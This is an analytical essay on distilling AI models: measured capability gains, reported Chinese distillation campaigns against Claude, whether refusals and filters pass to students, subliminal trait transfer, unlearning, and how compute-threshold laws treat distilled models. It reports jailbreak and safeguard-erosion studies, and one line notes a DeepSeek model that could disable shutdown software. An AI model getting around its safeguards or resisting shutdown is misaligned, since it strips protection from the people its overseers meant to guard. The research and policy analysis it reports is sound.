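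Training a 4-billion-parameter student model on only the actions of a 27-billion-parameter open teacher model raised the student's score on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps, from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised the score to 35%. Training the same student on only the visible outputs of a closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the reasoning summaries its API returns raised the AppWorld score from 7% to 48%. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 3% to 28%.

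These are large gains for a very small model, and they weaken the case that hiding traces protects a model's capability. A student given Luna's exact traces might have done even better, so the gains don't contradict OpenAI's result. They also start from a low base, so a developer whose model already completes half of these tasks should expect to gain less.

Kopiczko and colleagues report the student's score before distillation, so the gain can be measured directly. A comparison of two distilled students is harder to interpret. In Jiang's experiment, the student did far better at competition mathematics when trained with the teacher's working than without it. But even the higher score, 67.8%, was below the student's score before this training, which its developers had reported as 75.5% on the larger test from which Jiang's problems come. The evaluation settings may have differed, but it's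 quite possible that the distillation didn't improve the student's mathematics.

### The size and price of the reported campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic made the attributions itself, and nobody outside the company has verified the counts. In an Interconnects article, Lambert used the counts to estimate that Moonshot and MiniMax together had generated 150 to 400 billion tokens of training data, mostly from MiniMax, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 came to about 20 billion tokens, and he considered ten times as much a reasonable amount to use.

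CNAS cites Lambert's estimate and adds that the total exceeds R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". It puts that data at 6.4 billion tokens, which makes the total 23 to 63 times as large. Epoch AI's essay puts the data at about 4 billion. Anthropic has since attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made between April and June 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* from SCSP, a Washington think tank concerned with technological competition. At Lambert's estimated number of tokens per exchange, those would add roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens.

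These totals are rough because the number of tokens per exchange is a guess. An agent's requests may also repeat much of the earlier conversation, so the amount of distinct text could be much lower. A distiller who uses a model to clean data or grade answers may keep only a small part of the model's output. The totals could also be too low, because the counts include only activity that Anthropic detected, and the same firms may have used other providers.

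Buying a frontier model's outputs costs far less than training a frontier model. In early 2026, Anthropic's list prices were $15 per million output tokens for its Sonnet models and $25 for its Opus models. At those rates, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost between $2 million and $10 million. CNAS puts the cost of a frontier training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites a projection by Epoch AI of more than $1 billion by 2027. The outputs would cost a few per cent of one such run at most. A dataset the size of R1's would cost $60,000 to $100,000, and the Stanford researchers who made Alpaca in 2023 paid OpenAI under $500 for their data. These figures exclude the cost of prompts and failed attempts, and a distiller who buys access through resellers may pay quite different prices.

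The price of the outputs is only part of the cost of a competitive model. The distiller also needs a strong pretrained model and, to get near the frontier, a large amount of reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that most of the compute in reinforcement learning is used to generate the student's own attempts, which another company's model can't supply. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so access to American models has not removed the need for those experiments. A smaller group that wants a good model for only one purpose can avoid most of these costs by downloading an open-weight model. The s1 training run, for example, took about seven hours on one chip.

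For a Chinese developer, the main saving may be computing power rather than money. Export controls limit how many advanced chips such companies can buy, but when they query an American model, the computation runs on the American provider's chips. Lambert therefore calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" and says it suits firms with more money than chips. CNAS makes the same point in warning about the effect on export controls.

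### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

CNAS infers the value of distillation from the effort that companies put into it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax compete in a harsh market, and CNAS thinks they would not run such elaborate campaigns unless they benefited. It cites a researcher at Fudan University who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. It also notes that China has few companies that sell expert-written training data, and suggests that developers get training data from American models instead.

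This is reasonable evidence that distillation is useful to the firms, but weaker evidence that they depend on it, because a campaign costing a few million dollars could pay for itself even if it improved a model only slightly.

Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek is among the strongest Chinese developers, yet Anthropic tied it to only 150,000 exchanges, compared with 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. If distillation from Claude were the main source of capability, one would expect the developers with more exchanges to have stronger models. This fits Lambert's view that DeepSeek's exchanges were only a small experiment.

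The comparison has weaknesses. A small number of exchanges can matter, as s1 showed with 1,000 examples. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the whole dataset that DeepSeek used to distil R1. Anthropic's description does support Lambert's reading, since many of the exchanges were grading tasks, which usually produce short replies. But the count covers only Claude, and OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

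Beren Millidge explains the lack of Chinese data companies differently. American developers pay human experts billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which he describes as distilling from people. China has plenty of such experts, but Chinese developers use American models instead because the models are far cheaper and easier to deal with. On his account, losing access would make Chinese training data more expensive but would not stop progress. He also thinks the real obstacles in reinforcement learning are engineering problems, such as building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on, and that a teacher's outputs do little to solve them.

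Lambert likewise thinks distillation matters less than it did, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. In his later article on performance gains, he expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where its models are weak, and gives the example of a research-level physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. Given the dates, he doubts that Anthropic's Fable 5 had any influence on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, which left very little time to collect data, train on it and finish a model. Some influence is just possible, since Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of that model's release. The argument from timing also doesn't apply to older Claude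 models.

Comparing benchmark scores can't settle the dispute. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. A persistent lag like this could result from copying each new American model, but also from having less compute or from reading the same published research a few months later. The gap on Epoch AI's index of capabilities was narrowest, at about 3 points, when R1 came out in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic reported the distillation campaigns. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9 points. SCSP, which published these approximate figures and is worried about distillation, acknowledges that they can't be used to separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of copying.

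CNAS notes that Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and do worse on abstract puzzles, but this pattern is just as ambiguous. It could mean that scientific and programming skills are easier to distil, or that developers with limited compute concentrated on the skills customers pay for.

A White House memorandum of April 2026 held that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. A distilled model can overtake its teacher if its developer trains it further. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. Whether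 a Chinese model performs better or worse than an American one therefore doesn't show whether it learned from it. A Reuters review in November 2026 found Chinese developers training smaller systems on American models' outputs, but according to News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026), how common this is and how much it matters remain uncertain.

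A direct test would train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, under otherwise identical conditions. CNAS explains why no outsider can do this. The developer holds the base model and its private training data, the distilled data is scattered among American providers, and each full-scale run would be enormously expensive. Even if the test were run, the developer would presumably replace the missing distilled data with something else. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) considers a similar counterfactual: how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. It lists distillation among several American sources of Chinese capability, along with smuggled chips, espionage and purchased practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

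A smaller experiment could still narrow the disagreement. Researchers could take one open-weight base model and fine-tune one copy on a closed American model's outputs, a second on another open-weight model's outputs, and a third on its own best attempts. All three would then undergo the same long reinforcement learning and take tests they had not been prepared for. If the copies scored about the same, Lambert and Millidge would be right that the later training matters more. If the copy trained on the closed model's outputs scored much higher, restricting access to that model would have a real effect. Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to study similar questions, including whether open-weight models already provide the same benefit. CNAS also favours controlled experiments but warns that their results may not hold for the largest models. A teacher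 model that grades 10,000-token solutions may have a very different effect from one that grades 10-million-token solutions.

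## Do the teacher's safeguards pass to the student?

A regulatory licence would rest partly on a model's safeguards, and most of these don't pass to a student. A student can learn from its teacher's outputs to refuse dangerous requests, but only if the distiller wants it to, and deliberate attempts to teach this have sometimes made the student less safe. Other traits can pass unnoticed, depending largely on the student's starting weights.

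### What outputs can carry

When a customer asks a frontier model for help with malware, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. Separate filtering software may block the request or the reply, and the provider may close the account after noticing that it has sent fifty similar requests. An authority might consider all of these protections when it approves the model, but only the trained refusal is part of the model's weights.

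The filters and account monitoring run on the provider's computers, so a developer that collects the teacher's replies to train a student gets neither. The developer has to build its own, and if it publishes the student's weights, people who download them can run the student without filters or monitoring.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a safety filter that runs outside the model. A keyword list flags risky conversations, a second model reviews them, and the service may then retract the reply. In DeepSeek's own test of 1,120 questions about risky subjects, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the filter and 8.5% with it, while outright refusals rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter.

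A teacher's filters can still affect a student indirectly, by keeping dangerous answers out of its training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why Moonshot's Kimi K3, which does well on general benchmarks, scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their outside filters switched off. Claude's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's replies would contain few good answers to such requests. This explanation is a conjecture, and it assumes K3 learned a lot from Claude. A developer with less computing power might do worse on the hardest tasks even without distillation. K3 had still acquired some dangerous skill, since it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts.

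### Whether refusals survive

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but gave no measurements. Sokhansanj argued in July that too little is known to justify strong measures. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to study, among other questions, whether distillation transfers safeguards or strips them away.

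Few of the teacher's refusals are likely to transfer to the student. A distiller who wants a better programming model sends programming questions, which the teacher rarely refuses, and discards any refusals because they contain no code. The student therefore gets almost no examples of the teacher refusing. It may still refuse some requests because of its own earlier training, but distillation can weaken that tendency.

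In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues distilled larger models into small chat models using only harmless instructions. A Llama student then complied with 39.8% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, up from 12.2% before distillation. A Gemma student went from 16.0% to 51.4% on another. But fine-tuning Gemma on the same data without a teacher raised its rate to 53.2%, so in that case distillation was no worse than ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers left the special markers that chat models use to separate speakers out of the data, the distilled Gemma model complied with only 19.2% of the requests.

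A distiller who deliberately keeps the teacher's refusals may not do any better. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini to three open models. They collected o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages (requests worded to get around a model's refusals), fine-tuned the open models on those replies, and tested them on different prompts. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

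| Student | Unsafe answers before distillation | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The change in Llama was too small to distinguish from chance, but no student moved closer to the teacher. Zhang and colleagues partly blame what they call boundary replies, in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. An AI grader classified about a third of the replies this way. Removing these replies reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. A small student may learn from them to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where the teacher stops.

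Reasoning traces can cause a similar problem. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), students trained on R1's safe answers still gave harmful ones. The researchers found that in some of the traces, R1 failed to recognise a harmful request or spelled out dangerous details before refusing. Such traces train the student on unsafe steps even though they end in a safe answer.

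DeepSeek's R1 went through safety training with a reward model built from 106,000 labelled prompts, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that no such training is documented for the models DeepSeek distilled from it. On a Chinese-language test of recognising risky content, these students averaged 74.0%, slightly below the 76.2% of the models they started from, according to *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). Extra safety training then raised the students' average to 83.1%, so a developer can add safeguards after distillation.

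Developers can also design the distillation itself to improve safety. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers steered a teacher so strongly towards refusal that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless requests. Their student learned safer behaviour from it without learning to refuse harmless requests. Together, these experiments support Anthropic's prediction for a distiller who ignores safety, but they don't show that distillation always strips safeguards. They used small students, and none tested a model from the campaigns Anthropic reported.

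### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested models from some of the accused companies. NIST announced the first results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the test did not include DeepSeek's outside filter. The announcement also has a political purpose, and quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates", but an 86-point gap is too large to attribute to presentation.

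British and American government testers jointly examined Kimi K3 in July 2026. They reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out cyberattacks, but they did not say how often it complied (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The same month, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported more mixed results for a model from another Chinese developer, not one of the three companies Anthropic had named in February. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked for working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI again used downloaded weights for the Chinese models, while it tested the closed American models with their outside filters switched on. The comparison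 is fair for someone choosing between products, but it overstates the difference in how well the developers trained their models to refuse.

None of these tests can show that distillation caused the weaknesses, because outsiders can't compare the same model with and without the distilled data. A developer may have spent less on safety training. American models also vary. On DeepSeek's own risky questions, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time, not far below R1 without its filter, compared with 10.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Safeguards can also improve from one version to the next. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, although the model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

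Even if an open-weight student copied the teacher's refusals perfectly, they would offer limited protection, because users can remove them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

### Traits that pass unseen

A student can also acquire traits that its training data doesn't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

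1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without telling it about the animal.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. When that animal is the owl, the student also mentions owls in answers to everyday questions, according to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026).

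Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, and did not find it between models that had started from different random weights. They explained this mathematically. In a simplified version of the argument, the student has the original weights and the teacher differs from it by a small change *d*, which produces the trait. The teacher's output on any input then differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step of size *η* moves the student's weights by *ηJ*<sup>⊤</sup>*Jd*. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

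$$d \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J d) = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers unrelated to owls. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because matching the same outputs requires different changes to its weights.

Later work has found exceptions to this limit, mostly weak ones. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on number lists and selected those that named the teacher's animal more readily than any student in a control group. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter network, the median selected student became 35.3 percentage points more likely to name the animal. When the starting weights, size or architecture differed, the median gain was only 0.8 to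 2.5 points, and far fewer students beat the controls.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the instructions shown to the model. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time under the instructions used in training, but 12.9% of the time with no instructions.

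Ordinary text may carry hidden traits to a wider range of models than numbers do. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset of concise replies passed biases between different families of models. None of the defences they tried reliably found the biases in the data.

Weakened refusals can pass from teacher to student in a similar way to a fondness for owls. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed a teacher's refusals by altering its internal activity, then collected its replies to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained another copy of the same model on the replies and gave it 100 harmful requests. At the strongest setting, the altered Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of the requests and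 its student to 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. With Llama, the figures were 97%, 33% and 2%, and the student hardly changed until the teacher had almost stopped refusing. The replies were ordinary prose, so the students may have copied a more compliant tone that a careful reader could have spotted.

An outsider distilling a closed model usually starts from another company's base model, so subliminal transfer is weak. The risk is greater when people use one version of an open-weight model to train another. If an authority approves a teacher without noticing a flaw, the flaw could pass to other versions of the same model through data that looks harmless even when inspected.

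### Distillation after unlearning

Distillation can also make a safeguard more durable. Unlearning is training meant to remove a specific ability from a model, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. Current methods mostly suppress the ability, and a little fine-tuning restores it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used standard methods to suppress its Korean. They distilled this model into a randomly initialised student, which copied its behaviour but not the knowledge hidden in its weights. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the suppressed model recovered quickly, but the student learned much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean.

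In another experiment, the researchers trained the original bilingual model to match the outputs of an English-only model almost perfectly, but it still relearned Korean quickly. An authority that approves models by testing their outputs could therefore approve a teacher that seems to lack a dangerous ability when the ability is only suppressed.

Training a new network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly scrambling the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. They then used a milder version to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model resisted relearning better than after unlearning alone, but it scored 4.88 points lower on a general knowledge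 test. Some existing methods offered a similar trade-off.

This protection depends on the student starting with blank or heavily damaged weights. A developer could use it when making small versions of its own licensed model. A rival would normally start from a capable pretrained model, which may have already learned the dangerous material from its own training data. Removing that material from the teacher would not remove it from the rival's student.

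## Do compute thresholds catch distilled models?

Most American definitions of a frontier model start at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute, and a typical distilled model falls far below that. Distillation takes so little compute compared with ordinary pretraining that including it barely changes the student's total. Counting the teacher's training as well would put the student over the threshold, but the same rule could cover almost any model trained on recent web text, because that text includes output from frontier models.

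### A worked example

Suppose developers need a regulatory licence for any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. One developer trains a teacher model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and obtains the licence. A second company then distils a student model from the teacher.

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text: two to predict the token and four to work out how the weights should change. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training data, the total is therefore roughly

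$$C \approx 6ND$$

The student has 70 billion parameters, and the company pretrains it on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The company then buys 5 billion tokens of the teacher's replies and fine-tunes the student on them, which adds 2.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Generating text takes only the two operations per parameter needed to predict each token. If the teacher uses 200 billion parameters for each token, writing the replies took 2 × 200 billion × 5 billion = 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

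| What the rule counts | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The student's pretraining | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.300 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's replies | 2.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 6.302 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Generating the replies | 2.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 6.304 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| The teacher's own training | 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.063 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Without the last row, the student reaches about 6% of the threshold, and distillation accounts for less than 0.1% of its total. Distilling on much more data would still add little. Lambert's highest estimate for the data that Moonshot and MiniMax together took from Claude was 400 billion tokens. Generating that much with this teacher and training this student on it would add about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. To cross the threshold through distillation alone, the company would need about 114 trillion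 tokens from the teacher, more than seven times the student's pretraining data.

The example is realistic. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that pretraining took about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

The student passes the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold only if the teacher's training compute is counted. A law could count that compute toward the total of any model trained on the teacher's outputs, but those outputs are all over the internet. If one in 3,000 of an ordinary model's 15 trillion tokens of web text came from this teacher, the model would have trained on 5 billion of the teacher's tokens, as many as the distilled student did, and its developer might not know it.

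Counting only a share of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would avoid this, but the student would again fall below the threshold. If the teacher generates 10<sup>15</sup> tokens for all its customers over its lifetime, the 5 billion the company bought are one in 200,000. The student's share of the teacher's training would then be 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, less than the fine-tuning took. A workable rule would have to separate deliberate distillation from accidental exposure in some other way, such as by the developer's intent or by how closely the student's abilities match the teacher's.

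### How the laws define a frontier model

The laws below impose duties such as reporting, testing and publishing safety plans. None creates a regulatory licence, but a licensing law would need a similar definition of the models it covers. The last column applies each definition to the student model in the example.

| Law | Test | Status | Covers the student? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or over 10<sup>23</sup> if trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked | No |
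| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $100 million, or made by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at a cost over $10 million | Vetoed | No |
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | Presumption above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Law | Only by decision |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Law | No |
| RAISE Act, original (New York, 2025) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $100 million, or distilled from such a model at a compute cost over $5 million | Replaced | Possibly |
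| RAISE Act, amended (New York, 2026) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Law, effective January 2027 | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as California | Law | No |

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes two definitions in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The broader one covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A capable distilled model might have met it. But companies' reporting duties depended on the figures in the table until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) pointed out that the order did not mention distillation and left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order shortly afterward, on taking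 office in January 2025.

An early version of California's SB 1047 came closer to covering distilled models. It included any model trained with enough compute that one could expect it to match a 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP model of 2024 on common benchmarks. This might have covered a strong student, but the test still used compute to predict performance, and distillation makes that prediction less reliable. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with the $100 million cost floor. The final bill covered some models made by fine-tuning a larger one, but it would not cover the student in the example, because the company never had the teacher's weights and its fine-tuning used about 1/14,000 of the compute the bill required.

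The student's compute is 63% of the EU's lower threshold. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, and Recital 111 expressly includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so the total covers the second and third rows of the first table. The recital does not mention the training of the model that generated the data, and Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the Act does not address distillation. A 70-billion-parameter student pretrained on 24 trillion tokens would cross the EU threshold with or without distillation.

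The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. As a rough criterion, such a company takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company in the example had started from another developer's open-weight base instead of pretraining its own, the threshold would be 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a thousand times what it used for fine-tuning.

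The Commission can also decide that a student model trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, taking into account its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The EU could therefore regulate a strong distilled model without proving that anyone had distilled it, but officials would first have to notice the model and decide that it qualifies. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it is less capable than the presumption implies.

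California's SB 53 has no such designation power. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) reports that the law counts compute from both the original training run and later modifications, and applies most of its duties only to "large" frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) reports that Illinois has adopted the same test and that a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would make it federal law. A gap in the definition would matter even more under a true licensing law such as the proposed MONITOR Act.

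### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to close the gap in June 2025, when it passed the original RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities.

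The $5 million floor spared people who distil cheaply, such as someone who fine-tunes a small model for a few hundred dollars. For more serious distillers, the outcome depended on what "the final training run" meant, because the bill counted only the compute for that run, priced at average American cloud rates. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at around $100 million. At that rate, pretraining the student model in the example costs $6.3 million and fine-tuning it costs about $2,100. The student is therefore a frontier model if the final run includes pretraining, but misses the floor by a factor of more than 2,000 if the run includes only fine-tuning. Even if pretraining counts, a fall of about a fifth in the price of compute would take the student below $5 million.

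Other parts of the definition also left gaps:

- "Supervised learning" plainly covers fine-tuning on a teacher's replies. It fits less well when the teacher only grades the student's answers, since that is reinforcement learning.
- The student had to be smaller than the teacher, and developers of closed models rarely publish their size.
- A student that matched the teacher only in cyberattacks might not have had "similar or equivalent capabilities" overall.
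- The teacher had to qualify through its own compute and cost, so the clause did not reach a student of a student.

A bigger limitation was that the bill applied only to "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. A company whose only frontier model was a $6.3 million student would have had no duties under the bill. It could have trained about 15 such students before reaching the limit, so the clause would have done little to restrict a small rival that distilled a licensed model.

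The original RAISE Act would have applied more clearly to large developers that distil their own models. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student below it. Under the Act, this developer would have needed a safety protocol before deploying the student, if the student met the cost floor. It could not have deployed the student if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers' protocols would also have had to describe how they tested whether others could use a frontier model to create another one in a way that raised this risk. The teacher's developer would therefore have had to consider distillation even by companies too small for the bill to cover.

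### Why New York dropped the clause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53. Legislators accepted that text as the base but won some stricter terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result because it reduced the "patchwork" of state rules.

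These explanations all concern the bill as a whole. The clause probably disappeared because California had no equivalent, rather than because anyone negotiating the bill had decided that distilled models were safe or that the clause wouldn't work. Its vague scope fits the governor's complaint about specificity, but so do many other parts of the original bill.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the entire original article. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the new definition removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test. The definition counts compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". In the example, the preceding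 model is the student's own pretrained base. The company trained the student on the teacher's replies but did not modify the teacher, so the teacher's 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is not counted.

The rewrite also changed which companies have to comply. The original law covered developers based on how much they spent on compute, while the new one applies its main requirements only to developers with revenues above $500 million. Route Fifty points out that the spending test would have covered companies that invest heavily but have little revenue, including Chinese ones. Under the new law, a low-revenue company that trains a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP still has to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a full safety framework.

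New York's Department of Financial Services, which will enforce the law, has broad power to make rules. It could perhaps treat a developer's distilled version of its own model as a "substantially modified version" of the original, which would require a transparency report. It probably could not restore the distillation clause. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a regulation can clarify a statute's definition but generally can't override it. The department's new AI office may recommend changes to the law in its annual reports, the first of which is due in 2028.

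### Deciding whose compute to count

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that most published estimates of training compute include only the final pretraining run, and that no agreed standard exists. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold could therefore move work into stages that the law doesn't count. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including failed branches and the training of a teacher model. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that running more safety tests does not bring a developer closer to the threshold.

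DeepSeek reported direct training costs below $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. That figure left out the cost of R1, the model from which it had distilled some of V3's skills. But a regulator that added the full cost of R1 to that of V3 would count V3's base model twice, because DeepSeek built the published R1 on that same base.

Casper and colleagues would include services that a developer buys, such as queries to another company's model, but exempt open models and data that it gets for free. They would exempt these because information about how others made them is often unavailable and because anyone can already use them. The exemption also solves most of the web-text problem, since a developer would not have to account for AI-written pages it had collected from the internet.

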